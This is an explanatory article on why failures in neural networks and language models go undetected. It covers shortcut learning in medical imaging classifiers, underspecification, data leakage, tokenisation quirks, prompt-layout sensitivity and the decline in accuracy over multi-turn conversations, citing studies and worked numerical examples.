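# Why Experts Miss Failures in Neural Networks and Large Language Models

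## What is a hidden failure, and why do neural networks have them?

A hidden failure, or silent failure, is one that produces no error signal, so the system appears to work while doing the wrong thing. Such failures occur in many kinds of machinery, but neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and large language models such as those in ChatGPT, are especially prone to them. Most software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, but a neural network learns its behaviour from examples and returns some answer to almost any input. A wrong answer usually has the same form as a right one and takes the same time to produce.

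### From examples to answers

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units called neurons, loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that represents its strength. In a network that classifies photographs, for example, the first layer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. Each neuron in the later layers multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on their connections, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. The last layer gives the answer, such as a probability for "cat" and another for "dog".

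With random weights the answers are worthless. Training improves them in a loop:

1. The training program feeds in an example for which it already holds the right answer.
2. It compares the network's output with that answer and computes the loss, a number that grows with the size of the error.
3. It works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. It shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more examples.

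After many rounds of training, the weights hold patterns that nobody programmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces.

Language models learn from text through the same loop. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the token that came next. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example "to be or not to …". If the model confidently predicts "the", the loss is high, and the update makes "be" more likely next time. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. The loss is about 0.1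 if the model gave "be" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave "be" a probability of 0.01.

That formula rewards the model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. Developers call this first stage pre-training. They follow it with post-training, in which people's ratings or automatic checks supply a reward signal, a score used to make some outputs more likely and others less. Post-training brings the model closer to what its developers want, but differences remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the mathematical objective often captures only part of what developers intend; for example, predicting the next word only partly aligns with giving people accurate help.

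Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes all the text so far, its context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random from the likely candidates, and adds it to the context. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end. In a chat product, the context holds the user's messages, the earlier replies and often a system prompt, which is hidden instructions from the company that runs the service. Unless developers add one, there is no step that looks up whether a statement is true. The model can produce the words "I don't know", but training determines how probable they are, as it does for any other words.

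Before release, developers test the model on examples they kept out of training, called a held-out test set, and on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that many teams share. If the model gets 9,800 of 10,000 test cases right, they expect about 98% accuracy on new cases of the same kind. They cannot tell from this which later answers will be wrong, and the estimate may not hold if real cases differ from the test cases, which is called distribution shift. They then connect the model to other parts, such as a chat window, content filters and web search, and deploy the whole system, so that real users or other programs begin to rely on it.

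Errors are also harder to measure after deployment. In training and testing, each example comes with the right answer, so a program can count the errors, but a customer who types a question into a chatbot doesn't supply the answer. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) makes this point about classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. Without labels, or right answers, for the new data, a team cannot compute the error rate directly. It has to monitor something else and hope that it changes when the error rate does.

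### Why ordinary software is easier to catch out

A payroll program's specification might require one and a half times the normal wage for every hour above forty, and some line of the code carries out that rule. If the program pays the wrong amount, a tester can point to the clause it violates and then to the line at fault. Many mistakes are caught before a tester has to trace them. Rabanser and colleagues describe two ways this happens. A compiler, which translates the code before it runs, rejects a function that receives the wrong type of input. Other errors trigger warnings while the program runs, or exceptions, which interrupt its normal execution and report what went wrong.

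The developers of a learned model choose the data, the loss and the shape of the network, but they cannot write down the correct output for every possible photograph or question. They also cannot find a fault just by reading the weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that ordinary software does something because a human specifically programmed it to, whereas generative AI systems are "grown" more than built. He reported that Anthropic researchers had traced some of the internal steps by which a model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", but had found only a small number of such circuits of the millions they expected to exist.

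Even the code that trains a network can have bugs that raise no error. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy gives the example of a programmer who mirrors some training images left to right, to add variety, but forgets to mirror their labels. The network can still work fairly well, because it can learn to detect mirrored images and flip its predictions to match. Karpathy writes that a misconfigured network throws an exception only if the programmer is lucky, and that most of the time it trains anyway but works a bit worse.

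Conventional software also has hidden failures, so neural networks differ from it in degree. The British Post Office's Horizon system, which the independent researcher Bajaj lists among AI disasters, was conventional accounting software. Its false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, and for years the people in charge treated its output as fact. Cloud engineers have long used the term "gray failure" for cases in which an application malfunctions while its monitor shows it as healthy. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) places silent failures of language-model systems in this lineage and adds a new type, "fail-plausible", in which the model turns an internal error into fluent, believable and false text.

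A neural network can give an answer where other software might have stopped. A classifier with two categories, cat and dog, typically gives two probabilities that sum to one. Given a picture of a bicycle, it still gives probabilities that sum to one, so it labels the bicycle a cat or a dog.

### Silent to whom?

A loud failure is one that monitoring tools detect. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) distinguish loud from silent failures in gateways, the software that passes requests from an application to several companies' models. Loud failures include crashes, error codes, rejected requests and health checks that time out. A silent failure returns HTTP 200, the code a web server uses to report success, and passes every standard health check even though the content is wrong. Pandey and Singh attribute this to monitoring tools that count any well-formed, timely reply as a success,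 even if half the conversation is missing from the model's context. They also argue that silent failures do the most damage because no alarm alerts an engineer. That is plausible, but their catalogue has five entries, only two of them silent, and both authors work for a company in the field.

Medical researchers define hidden failures differently. Many diagnostic classifiers come with a confidence score, so that a doctor can take over the doubtful cases. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) counts a failure as silent only if the classifier is wrong and the confidence score fails to flag the case. A misread scan with a low confidence score is still an error, but it isn't silent because the score flags it for review.

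Developers cannot reliably tell from a fault's design whether it will fail silently or visibly. *SPRING-5* (2026) tested this by giving defective tool documentation to agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and call software tools. Six families of defects that the researchers had designed to fail silently instead caused visible rejections or refusals, while four families designed around other kinds of defect failed silently. Of the sessions that went wrong, 54% in one set and 50% in another did so silently. An accuracy score would not have separated these sessions from the visible failures, because it marks both as wrong.

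### A formal definition

Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on who is measuring what. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, builds that dependence into a definition. Suppose a team has deployed a set M of measurements, M₁ to Mₙ. Each one turns the state s of the system into a number, such as the share of requests that fail, and each has a range of values that it normally gives when the system is healthy. Bajaj then defines a detectability predicate, a function with only two possible values:

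δ(s, M) = 1 if at least one measurement Mᵢ(s) falls outside its healthy range

δ(s, M) = 0 otherwise

A failure exhibits "evaluation blindness" when δ(s, M) = 0, meaning that every deployed measurement gives a value it would also give for a healthy system. If the team never changes M, the expected time to detection is infinite. In practice, such a failure surfaces when someone adds a measurement, notices harm outside M, or reads the outputs. Bajaj labelled about half of the public incidents in her collection as silent.

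She then separates two kinds of blindness by comparing M with a larger set, M*, which contains every measurement a team could compute from its available signals.

- Blindness is incidental if δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, M*) = 1. A suitable monitor exists and nobody installed it. One of her examples is a simple text filter for personal data that a team never configured.
- Blindness is structural if δ(s, M*) = 0. No calculation on the available signals can tell the failing system from a healthy one, so the team needs a new kind of evidence, such as human judgements of quality that nobody has yet collected.

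The distinction is useful because the remedies require such different amounts of effort, but it is less sharp than the notation suggests. Bajaj classes a bug in a training library as structural, though a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification, and one could equally say that the specification had been available all along. The predicate also has no term for false alarms. A team could bring δ to 1 for nearly every failure by setting the healthy ranges so narrow that the alarm never stops, but the team would learn nothing from it.

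### A chatbot that invents a refund rule

Air Canada's support chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. No such policy existed, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Bajaj attributes the failure to the lack of a component that checked the chatbot's claims against a live policy database before a customer read them.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the definition applies. An online shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. After an update, its chatbot starts telling some customers they have 90 days. The table lists three measurements the shop already takes and, in the last row, a fourth it could add.

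| Measurement | Healthy range | Week of the failure | Outside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | 0 to 0.5% | 0.2% | No |
| Typical response time | 1 to 3 seconds | 1.8 seconds | No |
| Customer rating after the chat | 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5 | 4.4 | No |
| Refund statements that contradict the written policy | 0 to 1% | 12% | Yes |

With the first three rows alone, δ = 0. The failure rate counts requests that got no reply, and every customer got a reply. A false sentence takes no longer to produce than a true one. Customers give their rating minutes after hearing good news, so it misses their disappointment weeks later at the refund desk, which reports to a different department.

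The fourth measurement uses a program that finds each sentence where the chatbot states a refund period and compares the number of days with the current entry in the policy database. The measurement's value is far outside the healthy range, so δ = 1. The database existed before the failure, so the blindness is incidental. The shop could also run the comparison before sending each reply and hold back any that fail. This matters if the mistake is rare, because one invented promise in ten thousand would hardly change a weekly percentage but could still lead to a lawsuit.

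Now suppose managers may waive the 30-day limit as they see fit, and nobody records when they do. The chatbot writes that managers usually accept late returns of faulty shoes. The shop can't check this claim against any database, or by combining response times and ratings in a new way. The blindness is now structural, and the shop has to ask its managers whether the claim is true.

### Where failures hide

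The shop's chatbot went wrong in one sentence, but the cause could lie almost anywhere between the training data and the customer. CSET cautions that surprising behaviour rarely has a single cause. The training data may contain a pattern that predicts the right answer only there, so the model passes its tests for the wrong reason. A capable model may fail on an input that looks easy to any person. The reward signal may favour something slightly different from what the developers want, or the training code may compute it wrongly, while the loss still falls as expected. After training, the inference engine, the software that turns the model's probabilities into text, can alter the answers even though the weights haven't changed. In an agent, a mistake at one step becomes part of the context for the next. The checks can also fail, when benchmarks and automatic graders pass bad work or when developers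 and users see no reason to doubt a fluent answer.

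## How can a model pass its tests for the wrong reason?

Training adjusts a network's weights to use any pattern that lowers the loss, even one the developers wouldn't accept as a reason for the answer. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A model that relies on a shortcut can do well on thousands of new cases if the pattern holds there too.

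### Two features that always agree

Suppose a hospital wants a program that returns 1 for a chest X-ray with pneumonia and 0 for one without. To keep the arithmetic small, each X-ray consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, is 1 if the lung shows a cloudy patch. The second, x₂, is 1 if the image carries the label of the portable scanner that nurses wheel to the beds of very ill patients. In the hospital's records, every patient with pneumonia has both and nobody else has either, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products:

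prediction = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

For a patient with pneumonia this gives w₁ + w₂, and for anyone else it gives 0. Every pair of weights that sums to 1 therefore fits the training data perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only the lung, and (0, 1) uses only the scanner label. The developers follow good practice and hold out a random fifth of the records for testing. But x₁ and x₂ agree in those records too, so both models score 100% on the test set.

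Then a patient with pneumonia has an X-ray on the fixed machine, so x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The model with weights (1, 0) outputs 1, but the model with weights (0, 1) outputs 0 and misses the pneumonia.

The model the hospital gets depends on the starting weights, which developers usually draw at random. A number called the random seed fixes the draw. If the loss is the squared error, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. The two inputs are equal, so both weights always change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Training that starts at (0.6, −0.4) adds 0.4 to each weight and ends at (1, 0), while training that starts at (−0.4, 0.6) ends at (0, 1). This is an example of underspecification, in which many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

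Now suppose one in ten of the pneumonia patients has no visible patch, but all of them have the scanner label. Then (0, 1) is the only pair that makes no errors, and training moves toward it from any starting point. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure. It cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. When a problem is underspecified, developers can rule out the shortcut without lowering the test score. But in a structural failure, the model that relies on the lung scores lower than the one that relies on the label, so a team that picks the model with the highest score picks the one that uses the shortcut.

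### One training recipe, many models

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, looked for underspecification in realistic systems. They trained the same model several times, changing only a detail such as the random seed, and confirmed that the copies scored similarly on the ordinary held-out test. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen or altered to probe one kind of behaviour. If the copies differ much more on a stress test than on the ordinary one, the training data did not determine that behaviour.

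Their first case was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Fifty copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs (standard deviation about 0.1 percentage points) and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions (standard deviation 2.4 points). A copy's rank on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its rank on the pixelated ones, so a team could not have found the copies that handled pixelation best by choosing the top scorers on the first.

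The medical systems showed a similar pattern. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the ordinary test. Fifteen versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury had nearly equal scores until the team shifted the time of day in the patients' records and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores then fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different moments. The time of a blood test partly reflects ward routine, which may differ at another hospital.

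The team also trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch. They then fine-tuned each copy (trained it further on a specific task) 20 times. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at deciding whom a pronoun refers to. Yet the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some models relied on the stereotype as a shortcut much more than others, and the highest accuracy was possible without it.

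The evidence is weaker for a model for skin conditions, where chance could explain most of the extra variation between skin types. But changing seeds produces only a few of the models that a recipe could, so the experiments probably understate the problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that, because results vary between seeds, researchers need more evidence to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another.

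In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) repeated the exercise with 278 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained each one on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave it a map. They then fine-tuned the models to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the stress test mixed the two groups.

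All 278 models had pretraining losses within 5% of each other, but their best accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. The median model scored 89% on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, and models that failed on mixed groups did as well on these examples as models that succeeded. Choosing models by loss would not have helped either, because only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best.

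The cause was the internal map each model had formed. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation, their accuracy on mixed groups rose from about 7% to 27% and 28%. Training them to copy its outputs did not produce a similar gain, even though it brought their next-token predictions closer to the good model's. The experiment used a small artificial world, but transferring representations also worked in two small real language models.

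Chance may play a smaller role in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions grow more alike again across random seeds late in training, while smaller models' predictions never do. But the city experiment is a reason for caution, because models can agree on the next token and still differ on a task they have yet to learn.

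### X-rays that gave away the hospital

The scanner label in the toy example is based on a real problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The network reached 0.931 on held-out patients from the same two systems, but 0.815 on patients from a third system, in Indiana.

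A pneumonia model reached an AUC of 0.931 on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH combined, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when the researchers scored it on each hospital separately. Much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images.

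To test this explanation, the researchers drew equal numbers of patients from both hospitals and set the pneumonia rate in each group. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on held-out patients from the original two hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose on the original hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the controlled comparison supports the explanation.

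Zech and colleagues followed the rules of testing by assigning each patient from the two hospitals to either the training set or the test set, never both. But a random split gives both sets the same mixture of hospitals, and so the same link between hospital and disease. A larger test set split this way would have measured the inflated score more precisely without correcting it.

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive images came from figures in publications and from websites, and its negative images came from the NIH, so any difference between the sources coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The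 researchers also took a positive and a negative image and swapped the small markers that show the left or right side of the body. This shifted the predictions far more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

### Subgroups inside a good average

Sometimes the test set contains cases that would expose a shortcut, but too few to change the average score. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a model for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases already had a drain.

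| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The overall figure matched earlier published work and gave no cause for concern. But the model did worst on patients without a drain. These patients most need a diagnosis, because they have usually not been treated yet and an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

A radiologist found this by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing how many lacked a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing the important subgroups in advance. This showed that a hip-fracture model that caught 98.1% of all fractures caught only 90.0% of the subtle ones. An automatic method, which groups images that the network represents similarly, found the drain subgroup again but found no useful separation in a set of limb X-rays. A list omits any subgroup its author doesn't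 think of, an auditor can overlook a rare pattern, and the automatic method fails if the network represents two subgroups alike.

### When the test leaks into the training

Data leakage occurs when the way researchers collect or prepare data creates a link between the inputs and the answers that will not exist in real use. The simplest case is a test example that also appears in the training data. If a model is right on 70% of new cases but has memorised a fifth of the test set, it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. The same problem arises in language models when benchmark questions appear in the pretraining text.

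*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types of leakage, several of which are easy mistakes to make. Researchers may use the whole dataset to choose the most useful inputs before they split it into training and test sets. They may put samples from one patient in both sets, or test on data older than the training data. They may also include an input that reveals the answer. One model for predicting high blood pressure was given whether the patient took drugs to treat it.

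Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. One review in law found pitfalls in 156 of the 171 papers it examined. These figures do not show what share of all studies have leakage, because the survey collected reviews that had found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the count is far too low, because systematic checks in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled.

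Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined four papers on predicting civil wars, all from leading political science journals. The papers had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one of them, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information from the test set entered the training. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in all four, the complex models were no longer substantively better. Readers could have found these errors only by checking the code and data.

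Peer review and a wide readership are therefore weak protection. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 oncology paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered its leakage. Narayanan reports several such failures in his own applied work and expects more.

### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Most of the medical classifiers above learned from one or a few sources. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that large models, which learn from far more varied data, also pass tests for the wrong reason. The clearest cases involve vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

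*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, since most of the questions are multiple choice. On a microscopy benchmark with five options, for example, random guessing would score 20%, but GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 61.5% with them. Models also described images they had never received, so a failed upload could lead to a confident diagnosis instead of an error message.

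The same team then trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had not seen the test questions before, but they shared hidden regularities of wording and structure with the training questions. Those regularities served as x₂, and relying on them raised the model's score. Asadi and colleagues conclude only that such scores cannot show whether vision-language models use images.

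To test whether models use the image, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each question fixed and changed the X-ray. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions and models that anyone can download. One of the five vision-language models, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. Another changed its answers about as often when the new X-ray had the same finding as when it had the opposite one. The other three used the image only in part, changing 48% to 54% of their correct answers when an X-ray with the opposite finding replaced the original. A medical language model that received no images scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the vision-language models.

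Other work suggests that many models pass tests for the wrong reason, some more than others. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical questions, and accuracy fell by 2.4 to 27.9 percentage points, depending on the model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from realistic visual questions and found that even the best of 15 models often relied on them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models relied on a link between sentence structure and subject area. Its results for closed models such as GPT-4o are tentative because outsiders cannot check the training data, and it did not test reasoning models.

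### Which remedies help?

More varied data helps if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the answer. In the toy example, a million more records with x₁ = x₂ would change nothing, but a few patients with a cloudy patch and no scanner label would determine the weights. Pooling data from hospitals with different disease rates can add a shortcut, as the pneumonia model showed. Removing known shortcuts by hand is not enough either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that COVID-19 models still exploited differences between data sources after the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs and removed several other clues to the source. For vision-language models, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* found that fine-tuning on varied synthetic examples reduced reliance on misleading patterns, even those absent from the fine-tuning data, but lowered overall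 performance somewhat.

Testing at new sites is the most direct way to check whether a model works elsewhere, and it exposed problems in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 models. But it misses shortcuts that work at both the original and the new site. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is linked to the disease at both sites, a model that relies on it also passes the external test for the wrong reason.

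Stress tests can catch such a case because they change the suspected shortcut and keep everything else the same. For a vision-language model, the simplest stress test is to remove the image without telling the model. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower, so that version of the test understates the problem. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another, since D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between most of theirs. Once a test has identified a shortcut, the fix can be simple. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and the model scored just as well on the ordinary test.

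Reporting results by subgroup would have exposed the chest-drain problem, but only if someone had recorded which patients had drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about differences in image quality that clinical records omit. Some training methods protect the worst-off subgroup, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that they typically assume developers can already identify the subgroups. Researchers are now trying to automate the search for shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of training texts, proposes surface patterns that might serve as shortcuts, and writes a small program to detect each one. A second language model then edits texts to test whether the classifier depends on the pattern.

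## Why does a capable model fail on inputs that look easy?

A model that relies on a shortcut fails when the data change, for example at a new hospital. A language model can also fail when the task stays the same and only its form changes, such as when a developer replaces a colon in the prompt with a dash or a user gives the details in five messages instead of one. The two versions are equally easy for a person, but the network receives different numbers for each, and its training may have covered one much better than the other.

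### From letters to tokens

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number. For each ID, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. GPT-4's tokeniser, for example, cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The three ID numbers don't show that the word contains three r's. The model can learn spelling only indirectly, from text in which people spell words out. This is why chatbots in 2023 and 2024 could write working programs and still say that "strawberry" has two r's.

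The leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly. Many of them write out intermediate steps before they answer, and once a model has written s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, each letter is a separate token that it can count. Models with access to tools can also run a one-line program to count the letters. But the question is so famous that its answer appears in training text, so a random string of letters makes a better test.

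Numbers cause a similar problem. If a tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, 234 is one token but 1234 becomes "123" and "4". The tens digit, 3, is in the middle of a token in 234 but at the end of one in 1234. A child adding on paper lines up the columns, but the model has to learn which token positions match which columns for each way of splitting a number.

### Wording and layout

Layout changes the tokens too. Many vocabularies store a word together with the space before it, so a prompt that ends in "Answer:" leads to a token such as " Paris". If the developer adds a space after the colon, the model has to continue from a sequence that is rarer in training text. This difference affects every layer of the network and can change the model's answer when two answers have similar probabilities.

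*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) measured how much a prompt's layout affects accuracy. The researchers searched 320 layouts that kept the prompt's meaning the same, and calculated the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layout. Across 53 tasks, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 percentage points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. The researchers had to score the two models differently, so the gap between them is poor evidence that a better model is less sensitive to layout.

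Later models are less affected by changes in wording. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on complete requests rewritten as lists of bullet points. The models kept 95.1% of their original scores on average, though three smaller ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, kept only 86% to 92%. The test used one kind of rewriting and didn't search for the worst one, so rare layouts could still do much more damage. Such failures also happen outside experiments. A single line in the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made its work worse for users.

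### Order, clutter and length

Most language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through a step called attention. For each token, the network scores the relevance of that token and every earlier one. It converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 and uses the weights to mix the tokens' information.

The order of a prompt matters because the model processes each token using only the text up to that point. It can use the question to interpret the facts as it first processes them only if the question comes first. A model that writes out its reasoning can go back over the facts, which reduces the problem, but facts in an unusual order can still lead it to start a calculation in the wrong place.

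A small calculation shows how extra text can drown out a fact. Suppose the token with the needed fact has a relevance score of 7 and n other tokens have a score of 0. The standard formula gives the needed token a weight of

e⁷ / (e⁷ + n)

Since e⁷ is about 1,097, the weight is 0.52 when n is 1,000 and 0.01 when n is 100,000. To keep the weight at 0.52 in the longer text, the model would have to give the needed token a score of about 11.6. Irrelevant text does more harm if it resembles the needed fact. Adding ten tokens of such text, each with a score of 6, to the shorter text cuts the weight from 0.52 to 0.18.

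Real models perform this step many times in parallel and across many layers, and training on long texts can teach them to produce sharper scores. The formula therefore describes a tendency, not a fixed limit. Irrelevant additions can also trigger a learned shortcut. School arithmetic problems nearly always require every number in the text, so a model that has learned to use every number may use the price of a hat to answer a question about apples.

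The position of a fact in the input also affects whether a model uses it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave models a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of the questions correctly when the document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was tenth, which was slightly below the 56% it scored without any documents. This may be partly because common ways of encoding position favour nearby tokens, while the first tokens tend to attract attention from the whole text, so a fact in the middle has neither advantage.

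In newer models, the problem appears in much longer texts. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey on a personal website, compares results on MRCR v2, a test in which a long conversation contains several near-identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. GPT-5.2 scored 98.2% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and seemed to have solved the task, but it couldn't be tested beyond its limit of 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 accepts up to a million tokens, and its scores declined beyond 256,000. The test measures how well models tell similar passages apart in long texts, so it doesn't show whether they still do worst on information in the middle.

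### The same task over several turns

Conversation combines several of these problems. The details arrive in pieces, the text grows, and the model's own replies become part of its context. Laban and colleagues used the same task in each condition to separate the effect of conversation from the task's difficulty. In one of their examples, a school problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

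The researchers split such problems into "shards", each with one piece of information. In one condition, the model received the whole original request. In another, it received all the shards together, as bullet points. In the third, a second language model played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. Suppose the model receives the rate of 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60 before the detail about melting. If it answers right away, it will give 3 hours, then have to discard that answer when the last detail arrives.

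The experiment covered 600 requests of six kinds and 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ten runs per request, it produced more than 200,000 conversations. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the details came one at a time. GPT-4.1 shows the pattern on the four kinds of task where an answer is simply right or wrong:

| Task | Whole request | Bullet points, one message | One detail per message |
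|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Database queries | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |

The middle column shows that the researchers lost little information when they split up the requests. The scoring also favored the models, since they could try several times and a conversation counted as a success if any answer was correct. In a check of several hundred conversations, errors by the simulated user or the scoring software disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%.

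For each request, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Spreading the request over multiple turns lowered the scores of the good runs by only 16%, but more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs, to about 50 points. This wider gap matters more to a developer than the change in the average score, because a developer who tries a conversation once and gets the right answer has learned little about whether the next user will get it too.

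Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and developers can set it to zero to reduce randomness. This cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 with whole requests, but the gap stayed at about 30 points in conversations. Small differences early in a conversation can lead to different replies, which then affect the rest of it.

Laban and colleagues identified four behaviors behind the drop. Models propose full solutions too early, filling in missing details with assumptions. They build on their earlier wrong answers, give too much weight to the first and last messages, and write long replies that introduce more assumptions. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were a third longer on average. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two parts was enough to cause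 most of the problem.

### Newer models and the cause of the drop

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. The models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

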